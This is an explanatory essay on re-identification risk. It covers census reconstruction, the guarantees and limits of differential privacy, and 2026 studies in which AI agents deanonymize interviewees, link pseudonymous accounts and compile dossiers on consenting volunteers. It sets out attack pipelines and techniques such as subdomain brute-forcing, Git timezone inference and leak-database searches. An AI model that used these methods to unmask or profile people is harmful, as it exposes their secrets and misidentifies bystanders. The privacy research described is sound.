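Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns identities differently. He and Josep Domingo-Ferrer made a similar objection in 2023. Calculating how far the reconstructions can differ from one another is a good answer to this. Suppose that in each of 1,000 blocks, two neighbours could exchange their answers on ethnicity without changing any table. There would be 2^1,000 possible reconstructions, but only 2,000 people's ethnicity would be in doubt. Abowd's team calculated that no more than 20.1% of records nationwide could differ from the Bureau's file in race or ethnicity. That limit does not cover exact ages, which could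 also vary within a bracket.

Dick and colleagues instead ran many reconstructions and ranked the records by how often they appeared. The Bureau's chief scientist and her predecessor endorsed the method, but *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) disputed that it threatened anyone's privacy.

In *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), critics argued that reconstructing the records of over 90% of people takes little more than looking them up in the tables. If so, the Bureau was wrong to blame advances in computing, but that hardly makes the tables safer. The critics also pointed out that the Bureau had never published a reconstruction that included relationships within households, which the tables may not be enough to determine.

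That gap matters for judging the harm, because neighbours can often see a person's race and ethnicity for themselves. Abowd and colleagues worried more about details such as same-sex marriages and adopted children, but they did not reconstruct those. The history of census confidentiality in *It's None of Their Damn Business* includes no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. The Bureau showed that its 2010 protections had failed by its own standard, since anyone could reconstruct the kind of records it had forbidden releasing, but it did not show that the failure had hurt anyone.

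### The guarantee of differential privacy

Nissim, Adam Smith (of the composition attack), Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry proposed differential privacy in 2006. Let M be a procedure that takes a database, uses some randomness and publishes a result. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

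Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy loss. If it is 0, the result cannot depend on the data at all. If it is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

A publisher can add random noise to a count, with the probability of an error x proportional to e^(−ε|x|), so larger errors are less likely. Adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of publishing any given number by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the error is about 14.

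Suppose Hospital 1 had published its number of AIDS patients this way. Alice's employer knows every other patient's diagnosis and thinks there is a 50% chance that she has AIDS. Seeing the count multiplies the employer's odds by the probability of that count if she has AIDS, divided by its probability if she does not. The definition keeps this ratio between e^(−0.1) and e^0.1, so the employer's estimate stays between 47.5% and 52.5%.

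The initial 50% could come from office gossip, another hospital's tables or an agent that has searched the whole web, and the new release would still shift the odds by at most the same factor. Ganta and colleagues proved that two relaxed versions of differential privacy also withstand arbitrary outside knowledge.

Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, however much computing power or time an attacker has, as long as the processing does not go back to the original data. Suppose an attacker runs the published result through a program, and T is any set of the program's possible outputs. The output is in T exactly when the published result is in a certain set S. The definition covers every S, so it also covers every T.

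### Losses add up

Publishing more data weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. Suppose the hospital publishes ten such counts, each with ε = 0.1 and fresh noise. The probability of the whole series is the product of ten probabilities. Alice's data can change each by a factor of at most e^0.1, so it can change the product by a factor of at most (e^0.1)^10 = e^1.0, or about 2.7. The privacy losses add up to 1.0, and the employer's estimate could rise from 50% to as much as 73%. If all ten releases count the same thing, averaging them also cuts the typical error from 14 to about 4.5.

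If two hospitals each publish data with a privacy loss of 0.1, a patient of both has a total privacy loss of at most 0.2, even if neither hospital knows what the other has released. The k-anonymous tables gave no such limit, and Alice's employer narrowed her diagnosis from several possibilities to one by comparing them.

Someone still has to add up the privacy loss across releases. A hospital that published a new figure every week with an epsilon of 0.1 would reach a total of 5.2 in a year, which in principle is enough to raise the employer's confidence from 50% to over 99%.

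### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition does not limit how large ε can be. In 2021 the Census Bureau chose a total of 19.61 for the redistricting data from the 2020 census, under a slightly relaxed version of the definition. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the formal guarantee alone rules out very little. The Bureau split that total among many tables and levels of geography, and the real leakage may be far below the limit. Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system withstood attacks that begin by reconstructing records. But with a total this large, the evidence of safety comes more from tests against particular attacks than from the proof.

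Errors do the most damage in small counts. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 100,000 but makes the count for the 16-person Alabama block useless. The Bureau could reduce the error only by accepting a larger privacy loss, and Dinur and Nissim's result means that no technique could avoid this tradeoff altogether.

Differential privacy also lets an attacker learn general facts about a population and apply them to individuals. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as white alone, so an attacker can be 96.7% confident that a resident called Jane Doe did too. Abowd and colleagues do not count this as a breach, because the attacker could have drawn the same conclusion if Jane had never answered. That is a sensible standard for a statistical office, whose job is to find general facts, but it may not reassure Jane if an insurer infers something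 about her health in the same way.

Differential privacy gives institutions little help with their own secrets because its limit on privacy loss grows with the size of the group. A family of five can lose five times as much privacy as one member. A steady fall in births at a hospital, which might hint that its maternity ward will close, shows up across hundreds of records and would still be visible after the noise is added.

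Differential privacy fits free text poorly. A doctor's letter has no total to which a publisher could add noise. To release one letter with ε = 1 and protect everything in it, the publisher would need a procedure where the probability of any given output differed by at most a factor of about 2.7 between any two possible letters. Such an output could carry hardly any of the letter's meaning. A larger ε would preserve more of the meaning but give a weaker guarantee. A hospital can train a language model on thousands of letters under differential privacy and publish the model, but readers then don't get the letters themselves.

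### The American ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, stopped it from using differential privacy in new publications. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires the Bureau to coarsen its figures or, as a last resort, withhold them, and forbids adding noise to any of them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban on noise includes swapping and synthetic data. The policy therefore rules out the main protections of both the 2010 census (swapping) and the 2020 census (differential privacy).

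The 2020 data remain as published. Outside researchers who use the Bureau's confidential files and staff who write journal articles may still use noise if they add a disclaimer. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the current plans for publishing the 2030 results do not include differential privacy.

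A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. In the same report, carried by Michigan Public as *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd predicted that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 redistricting data and that most mapmakers would find them unusable. Data users had the same fears about the noise in the 2020 data. Alabama officials sued unsuccessfully to stop it, and states drew their voting districts from the noisy figures.

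Accounts differ on how much data will disappear. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), drawing on attendees' notes from an August conference session, reported that officials had confirmed the loss of entire data sets. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reported from the same session that the Bureau was not discontinuing any data products. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data or both.

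The ban does not remove the risk of reconstruction. Coarser figures that are still exact protect people only if the Bureau publishes few enough of them. Rounding to the nearest ten introduces an error of at most 5. If a reader can work out a withheld figure by subtracting the others from the total, the Bureau has to withhold some of the others as well. Johnson and Bowen note in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

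### Which methods depend on the attacker

| Method | What protects people |
|---|---|
| Removing names and other listed details | The attacker has no outside facts that match what remains |
| k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness | The attacker has no unexpected outside facts and no overlapping release |
| Swapping | The attacker needs certainty; one who accepts some errors can ignore it |
| Coarsening or withholding totals | The published figures are too few to work out the rest |
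| Differential privacy, small total loss | The proof, whatever the attacker knows or does |
| Differential privacy, large total loss | Mostly the failure of the attacks that people have tried |

An attacker's effort matters separately from the attacker's knowledge. Alice's employer needed only two tables and the patience to compare them, while rebuilding the census records took specialist software and people who knew the tables well. A publisher can hire intruders to test a release, but their failure shows only that people with their skills and budget could not break it. Differential privacy with a small total privacy loss is the only method in the table whose protection depends on neither the attacker's effort nor the attacker's knowledge. It is hardly usable for interviews, clinical notes and forum posts, so their publishers mostly delete the identifying words and hope that nobody can identify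 people from what remains.

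## How well do AI agents re-identify people in de-identified text?

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had first deleted some identifying details, as publishers of interviews usually do. Over the following year, five studies used AI agents to try to identify the interviewees, and all five found matches. The researchers had no list of the interviewees' real identities, so they could not tell how many matches were wrong or how many they had missed. Other experiments used people whose identities the researchers already knew, which makes the results easier to check, but those people are unusually easy to find.

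### The Anthropic interviews

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, started with the 125 interviews with scientists, each of whom had been asked to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. These descriptions are quasi-identifiers because few people study the same narrow question with the same methods, and published papers list their authors.

A model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. For each one, an agent searched the web for matching publications, rated its confidence in every candidate and noted the evidence for and against it. Li repeated the search until no new candidate got the top rating. Seven interviews had a top-rated candidate, and Li accepted six of these matches after comparing the transcripts with the papers. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

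Finding the paper does not always identify the person. Some of the six works were theses, which have one author, but a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee to a short list. Li rejected the seventh match because the project was probably still under review. The agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same group, so this interviewee may become identifiable once the new paper appears.

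Some of the scientists had doubted their own technical skills or criticized colleagues, and some had described uses of AI that their institutions might forbid. Li reported the results to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and knew to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The results therefore come from lightly redacted interviews and may not apply to carefully edited transcripts.

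Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, but the researchers found that two of the names did not fit the transcripts. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found public evidence to support six identifications. One interviewee had described a philosophy of research in almost the same words as on a public profile. Neither this study nor Li's published names, so nobody can tell whether these are the same six people Li found.

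Two later studies searched all 1,250 interviews, including those with office workers and artists. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53 matches, and Wen and Li counted 43.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matches | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | The publication, checked by hand |
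| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | A person who fitted the transcript, in a human's judgement |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | A person whom several clues and public evidence supported |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | A person or a small group, such as a paper's authors |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | The same person in at least three of four runs |

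Wen and Li's filtering shows how unreliable a single run can be. In the first pass, the agent reported a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of them it had only found Anthropic's data set online, and in three it had found a business. That left 61 named people, and repeating the 60 searches added 11 more. Wen and Li then ran the agent up to four times on each of these 72 interviews and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. This eliminated 30 of the 72 names. A less direct search method added one match, for a total of 43.

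Repetition filters out lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake every time, for instance by choosing the better known of two people in a small field. The test may also discard correct names that the agent finds only occasionally. The 43 matches are 3.4% of the interviews. Scientists had a higher match rate than the other groups, and only three of the 125 creative professionals had a match.

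### People who had already named themselves

To measure accuracy, Lermen and colleagues needed targets whose identities they knew, so they collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their account descriptions. A model summarized each user's posts and removed anything that would lead straight to the person, such as web addresses, usernames and code repositories. The agent then had to find each person on the web using only the summary.

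The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to answer for almost all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each profile cost $1 to $4, and Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on all their experiments of this type.

These conditions favoured the attacker. People who publish a link to their CV have little reason to hide their employer or home town in their posts, whereas someone who wants to stay anonymous may take more care. The cleaning also kept universities, hobbies, and the names of colleagues and local cafés, because a search for any one of these would not lead to the user, but an agent can still combine them.

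Lermen and colleagues agree that most pseudonymous users would be harder to identify, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common among ordinary users, because a well-calibrated attacker who lacks evidence will decline to answer. Even if they are right, precision would fall. The agent guessed wrong for 7.4% of the Hacker News users. If it also guessed wrong for 7.4% of ordinary users and correctly identified only 10% of them, about 57% of the names it gave would be right.

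Two smaller tests on the discussion site Reddit give mixed evidence on whether the agent declines to name someone when it should, and neither sample is large enough to settle the matter. One used 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address in a forum about software careers. Much of what they wrote was generic, and the agent declined to name 26 of them, named nine correctly and got one wrong. The other used 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names, which the researchers had removed. The agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly, a precision of only 72%.

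### Picking one account out of 89,000

An agent that searches the open web produces one result for each target, and it is hard to tell how much that result depends on the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack that works on a fixed collection of profiles. It starts with a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person's Hacker News account, as a stalker who knows someone's name might do. They used 987 LinkedIn profiles, each with a known match among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, and removed direct identifiers from the accounts' descriptions.

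The attack has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads everything a user has posted and writes a short biography from it.
2. **Search.** A program turns each biography into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the most likely of the 100 accounts or none of them. A stronger model then examines that one pair in detail.
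4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives the match a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only matches above some threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer names but more reliable ones.

For comparison, the researchers adapted the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on the Netflix ratings. It compared 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gave more weight to rare ones. When 99% of reported matches had to be correct, this method found 0.1% of the targets, while the new attack found 4.4% with the search stage alone and 45.1% with all four stages.

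Most of the improvement came from having a model read the shortlist. The search stage could get the right account into the top 100 but often did not rank it first. The classical method was built for long lists of ratings and had little usable data here, so its 0.1% result mainly shows that it does not carry over to text.

The 45.1% figure is imprecise because it is based on about 445 correct matches and only four wrong ones. A few more errors would force the attacker to raise the threshold and lose many correct matches. Lermen and colleagues also tested how the number of accounts affects the attack, and there they report 33.0% for the same 89,000 accounts at the same precision. At 90% precision, the two tests give nearly the same results.

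The larger the group an attacker has to search, the fewer people the attack finds. These are the shares it found at 90% precision:

| Accounts searched | All four stages | Search stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45% | 12% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27% | 0% |

The full attack lost about nine percentage points with every tenfold increase in the number of accounts. The decline is gradual because singling out one person among ten times as many candidates takes only about 3.3 more bits of information, and many biographies contain more than enough. The last two rows are extrapolations of this trend far beyond anything the researchers tested.

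### Why film discussions reveal less

The same approach did badly when people talked only about films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, including one for horror fans. They treated each user's posts in the main forum as one account and their posts in the smaller forums as another, then tried to match the two. A model turned the posts into lists of films, with a date and an estimated rating for each, and the attack could use only these lists.

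The Reddit attack matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90% precision. In the Netflix attack, by contrast, eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records. The Netflix attackers took their information from the same record they were trying to find, so most of the details were right or nearly right. On Reddit, a model had to guess a rating from the tone of a comment, and nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the attack found 3% of these users, but 48% of those with ten or more films in common.

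Lermen and colleagues also excluded everyone who had no film in common, so the share re-identified among all users of these forums would be lower still. The LinkedIn attack did better because a career provides several unrelated facts, such as employer, city, university and speciality, while one popular film matches many people.

### The Netflix and AOL attacks repeated

Ko and colleagues gave agents the original Netflix data to see whether they could repeat the attack without a specially written program. The researchers drew 1,000 subscribers at random and made noisy notes on each, with half of the ratings off by one star and dates off by up to 21 days. They told the agents in plain language to compare films, ratings and dates. The agents could write and run code but could not search the web.

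With two known ratings, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right subscriber in 79.2% of cases, averaged over three random draws. The classical program scored 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on how much error in the dates it tolerated. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3%, and its results varied widely between draws, often because it left several candidates unresolved. With four ratings, the two agents scored 94.8% and 97.3%, and the classical program scored at most 91.8%. With eight, all the methods scored above 97%.

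Only GPT-5 had a large advantage, and only with two ratings. The test was also much easier than the original attack. Every target was certain to be among the 1,000 subscribers, and singling out one of them takes about 10 bits of information, compared with almost 19 for the 480,189 in the full data set. The experiment does show that an attacker no longer needs to know how to design a scoring formula.

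The AOL searches were a harder test because the agent had no list of candidates. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, a kind of search that had helped reporters identify a user in 2006. They selected 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers counted the ten they could support with public evidence.

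In one case the agent started with a person's searches about a specialized profession, local institutions and certain kinds of venue. Each clue fitted many people, but the agent found only one person in public records who fitted them all. Other people had searched for details of their own business that also appeared in public registers, or for the title of a creative project.

The researchers had chosen AOL histories with plenty of clues, so 10 out of 40 is not a success rate for AOL users in general. They also could not ask the people concerned whether the names were right. They could check their last experiment, which used ChatGPT conversation logs from a group of at most 12 people whose membership they knew. From 1,916 sessions, a model chose 30 with private content, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. Given all 30 together, the agent correctly named one person.

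Most of the other conversations narrowed the possibilities only to a broad group. The person the agent named had mentioned an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and several dated events, which matched a public career history. The researchers do not know how many people wrote the 30 conversations, so this result does not give a rate either.

### Interviews written about known people

Wen and Li's AgentDoxx uses realistic text about people whose identities are known. It starts with 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and link to pages that support it. One model collected facts about each person from the linked pages. A second model then wrote an interview in which that person discusses using AI at work, based on eight questions drawn from the Anthropic transcripts.

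The model had instructions to hint at direct identifiers without stating them. Two other models flagged transcripts that might have stated one anyway, and human reviewers checked those. The reviewers deleted a company's name if the speaker had founded it but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. When 30 people tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

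Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings. To stop agents from finding the original posts, they removed all r/IAmA pages from the search results. The five best combinations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five used models that anyone can download and run, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so an attacker does not depend on a company that could block the request.

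The agents failed mostly because the target's name never appeared in their search results. When it did appear, they identified the target in 91.2% of cases, but even with the best combination it appeared for only 53.3% of the interviews. Longer searches did not necessarily help. The five best combinations averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview, yet their results were within 1.3 percentage points of one another.

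The agents' own confidence labels made the results more useful to an attacker. For the six strongest combinations, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, partly because an agent could propose several names for one interview. Among names labelled high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. However, the labels do not mean the same thing for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 97% of the names it labelled "very high" but only 44% of those it labelled "high".

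Mistakes can harm people who have nothing to do with the interview. When the right person appeared in the search results but the agent chose a different answer, it named another specific person in 81.6% of cases.

The gap between 48% in AgentDoxx and 3.4% for the real interviews has several likely causes. Every AgentDoxx target has public pages about them, while many of the Anthropic interviewees may have little about them online. The model that wrote the AgentDoxx interviews was also told to include as many facts as it naturally could, and about half of the collected facts were stated or implied in the text. The Anthropic interviewees had no such instructions. Wen and Li also accepted a match in the real interviews only if the agent produced it repeatedly, while in AgentDoxx one correct name was enough.

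### Finding people or remembering them

A language model may recognize someone from the web text it was trained on, without searching, so an experiment on well-known people may measure the model's memory more than its investigative skill. Lermen and colleagues suspected that their models had seen Hacker News and Reddit during training, but probably not LinkedIn. They argued that memory could not fully explain their results, because the attack improved when the models reasoned for longer.

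That argument has become weaker, because longer reasoning can also help a model that relies on its memory. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. They had only the text and what they had learned in training, and longer reasoning still improved their answers.

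Wen and Li tested this more directly by running some of the models without web search. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, identified 2.8%. Every model they tested both with and without search did better with it.

The researchers also checked whether an agent had searched for the target's name before the name appeared in any result. Kimi K3 had done so in 22% of all interviews, which suggests that it had guessed the name from the transcript and was using the web to confirm it. When the researchers repeated the test without search, Kimi K3 still got 81% of those interviews right, but only 25% of the interviews where it had picked up the name from a search result. The Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra relied much more on what they found, so their results are better evidence of skill at investigation.

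The choice of targets probably made it easier for the models to identify people from memory. Wen and Li could remove r/IAmA from the search results but not from what the models had already learned, and most of the people in AgentDoxx are journalists, filmmakers, company founders or others with public careers. A model is unlikely to have learned much about someone who appears on only two web pages.

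It makes no difference to an attacker whether a model recalls a correct name or finds it by searching, and for people who write a lot in public, a model's memory is becoming a serious risk by itself. Iyyer tested Claude Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been published, so the model could not have memorized them. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

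A username is not a real name. Conference reviewers have usually published papers, so a model has plenty of their writing to learn from. Iyyer found that accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing the model had seen in training. A model's stated familiarity with an author was enough to predict whether it could recognize their writing. Removing names and places from a review would do little to prevent this, because the clues are in the writing itself.

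### Why the rate for an average person is unknown

Researchers must know who the targets are to calculate a success rate, and they usually know because the targets disclosed their identities, as the Hacker News users with LinkedIn links and everyone in AgentDoxx did. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the population, and the differences between professions show why. Averaged over all the combinations they tested, the agents named 51% of the professors with high confidence but 6% of the actors. A university page and a list of publications usually point to one professor, while many actors share a film's credits.

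Researchers can test re-identification without relying on people who have disclosed their identities by splitting one person's history in two and trying to match the halves. Lermen and colleagues did this with Reddit users' comments from before and after a one-year gap. The attack matched a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision, with 10,000 candidate accounts to choose from. But every user had written at least 200 comments over at least three years, and two halves of one account are likely to resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart.

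The real Anthropic interviews avoid both problems, but there is no answer key for checking the agents' identifications. The counts of 43 and 53 could be too high if some names are wrong, or too low if the agents missed people a better search would find. Ko and colleagues say their cases from real data show that agents can identify people this way, but not how often they would.

Researchers also don't know how many pseudonymous people have left a trace elsewhere that an agent could match. For the Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a version of their attack would still find 9% of those users at 90% precision.

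The test was too small to support that figure. Suppose an attacker searches for 10 million people, 1,000 of whom have a match. If the attack finds 9% of those matches, it gives 90 correct names. For 90% precision, it could then give only about ten wrong names, or one per million people searched. The researchers tested it on only about 5,000 users without a match. Even if it wrongly matched none of them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000. At that rate, it would give about 6,000 wrong names alongside the 90 correct ones, a precision of about 1.5%. To show 90% precision, researchers would have to run the attack on several million people who have no match.

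## What can agents find out about a person whose name is known?

A searcher who already has a name mainly has to find scattered facts and connect them, rather than pick one person out of millions. Other people may share the name, but an employer or a home town is usually enough to tell them apart. Researchers can check the results more easily than they could with the Anthropic interviews, because a volunteer can read the finished file and point out the mistakes.

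### Dossiers on volunteers

Paleka and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the AI evaluation group METR, had their agent compile dossiers on about 140 people, all of whom had agreed beforehand to be investigated. The study had passed an ethics review. According to a Russian news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), the agent received a name and enough detail to rule out namesakes, and it could read social networks, public registers, websites and photographs. It could also query commercial databases, including services that search data from old leaks, but it had no access to closed government or company systems.

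The leak services mean that the agent's sources were not all public in the ordinary sense, although anyone could pay to search them.

The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. They rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it. About 80% found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to find, and 27% rated the potential harm from disclosure as high.

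Some of the agent's findings were secrets. For one volunteer, it worked out the dates of two relationships and showed that they overlapped, exposing an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden. Another volunteer was sure that no website gave their home address and concluded that the agent must have deduced it. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, one dossier mentioned that the volunteer's father had gone missing years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. Other dossiers revealed a family tie to a senior military officer and a relative in a psychiatric institution. The agent also linked some volunteers to their anonymous accounts.

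Ordinary web searches would have missed some of this. The agent sometimes guessed subdomains by brute force, trying many possible addresses under a website's name to find pages that nobody had linked to. It also inferred time zones from Git, a program developers use to record changes to their code. Git stamps each change with the local time and its offset from universal time. If a developer's offset goes from +02:00 in May to −07:00 in June, they have probably travelled from central Europe to the American west coast.

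Some facts came from posts by relatives and acquaintances, so even a careful person can be the subject of a detailed dossier. The relative in the psychiatric institution had presumably not agreed to appear in one.

The volunteers are the best judges of whether a fact about them is true, but few are likely to know how long an investigation takes, so their figure of 30 hours is an impression. About 50 people did not complete the questionnaire and may have answered differently. People with dangerous secrets are also less likely to volunteer, so the study may understate the harm.

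### Agents against private investigators

A separate test gives firmer evidence on cost. The researchers hired three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, and gave them and the agent the same 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The questions covered topics such as family, relationships and home addresses. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

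| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators at about one-eighteenth of the cost, and it answered 15 questions that none of them got right. But the rules put the investigators at a disadvantage, since they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources. There were also only seven targets, so one unusually private or public person could noticeably shift the scores.

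The cost rises for harder facts. Each volunteer had about 12 or 13 questions, so a score of 55% is about seven correct answers. Each correct answer cost roughly $41 from an investigator and $2.30 from the agent. Raising the agent's score to 78% cost another $54 for about three more answers. That is nearly $19 each, still less than half the investigator's average.

### What the dossiers got wrong

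Almost 97% of the volunteers who reviewed their dossiers found at least one error. This is compatible with a rating of 8.2 out of 10, because a long document is likely to contain a mistake even if its error rate is low. A detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be settled. At a 3% error rate, and if errors are independent, a dossier with 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one. A 12,800-word document probably contains more than 115 statements.

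Some errors were harmless, as when the agent mistook a family cat with its own Facebook page for the volunteer's sister. In another dossier, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, and that person said such a claim could end a career. Of the false statements the study assessed, 13% could have caused serious harm. A reader who has already confirmed many surprising facts in a dossier has little reason to doubt a false one.

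One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false information. He thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed his birth year and home town on social media, and shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. According to 爱范儿, the agent noted in the dossier that the target seemed to be deliberately obscuring his details. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, using up 5% of the agent's budget. One person's attempt is limited evidence, but it shows the agent comparing sources instead of copying the first answer it finds.

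### What a pseudonymous account adds

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents can learn from a pseudonymous account. Its system, AutoProfiler, uses four agents. The first decides what to do next, and the second fetches the user's posts in batches of ten. The third infers personal details and gives each a confidence score from 1 to 5. The fourth compares the new details with the existing profile and resolves contradictions. They repeat this until no posts are left.

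The researchers ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written about 857 posts and comments each. It inferred an average of 86 details per user. Fewer than 5% of the users had given an explicit identifier, but 19% of the details concerned relationships, 9% health and 5.5% money. People reveal personal details in passing. In an example modelled on the real posts, a user asking for car advice remarks that a small two-seater would not suit someone who is 6'5".

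Users who disclosed sensitive matters tended to reveal less about who they were. Many people seem to manage the risk this way, deliberately or not, but it stops working once a searcher gets the name from somewhere else.

Du and colleagues tested the system's accuracy in several ways, and the results mean different things:

- **Reddit.** Two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferred details and agreed with every one that the system had scored 4 or 5, which covered 98% of them. They did not know who the users were, so this shows that the details follow from the posts. It does not show that the users had told the truth.
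- **Twitter.** The 220 users here were celebrities, academics and doctoral students. After software had masked names, places, organizations and numbers in their tweets, 82% to 91% of the inferred details were correct, depending on the group and the language model. The researchers checked the academics and students against their web pages, but a model judged the celebrities' profiles from its own knowledge.
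- **Invented users.** On a set of synthetic profiles with known answers, the version running on GPT-4 was right about 95% of occupations, 88% of locations, 81% of ages and 76% of incomes.

GPT-4 could also name 92% of the celebrities from their profiles, but it had the information that each one was a well-known public figure and could use what it had memorized about them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well it could identify ordinary users.

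AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds to profile a Twitter user, at a cost of $0.59. The researchers estimated that a person would need about an hour and cost 50 times as much. AutoProfiler reads only one platform, cannot search the web, and works less well on people who post little.

### What a fixed budget buys

The volunteer study prices a human investigator at $72 an hour. A short investigation, which answers a little over half of the intrusive questions, costs $284 from an investigator and $16 from an agent. A full dossier costs $2,160 from an investigator, if the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours is right, and $100 from an agent.

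| Product | People an investigator could cover | People an agent could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Short investigation | 352 | 6,250 |
| Full dossier | 46 | 1,000 |

The lower price lengthens the list and also changes how people get onto it. A company might be willing to pay $10,000 to identify an employee who leaks to journalists. If an investigation always exposes a leaker, then at $284 each, investigating someone is worthwhile only if the chance that they are the leaker is above 2.84%. The company would have to start with people it already had some reason to suspect. At $16 the threshold falls to 0.16%. In a firm of 500 people with one leaker, each person's chance is 0.2%, so investigating everyone is worthwhile even if no one stands out as a suspect.

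Cheap investigations also attract new customers. A jealous former partner with $100 could buy 83 minutes of a human investigator's time, which is unlikely to yield much, or an entire dossier from an AI agent.

Someone still has to read the results. At 240 words a minute, a 12,800-word dossier takes 53 minutes to read, which adds $64 at an investigator's rate. Reading a thousand would take about 890 hours. A buyer working at that scale will probably have a model read the dossiers and pick out the interesting people, and then errors such as a cat mistaken for a suspicious sister may go unnoticed.

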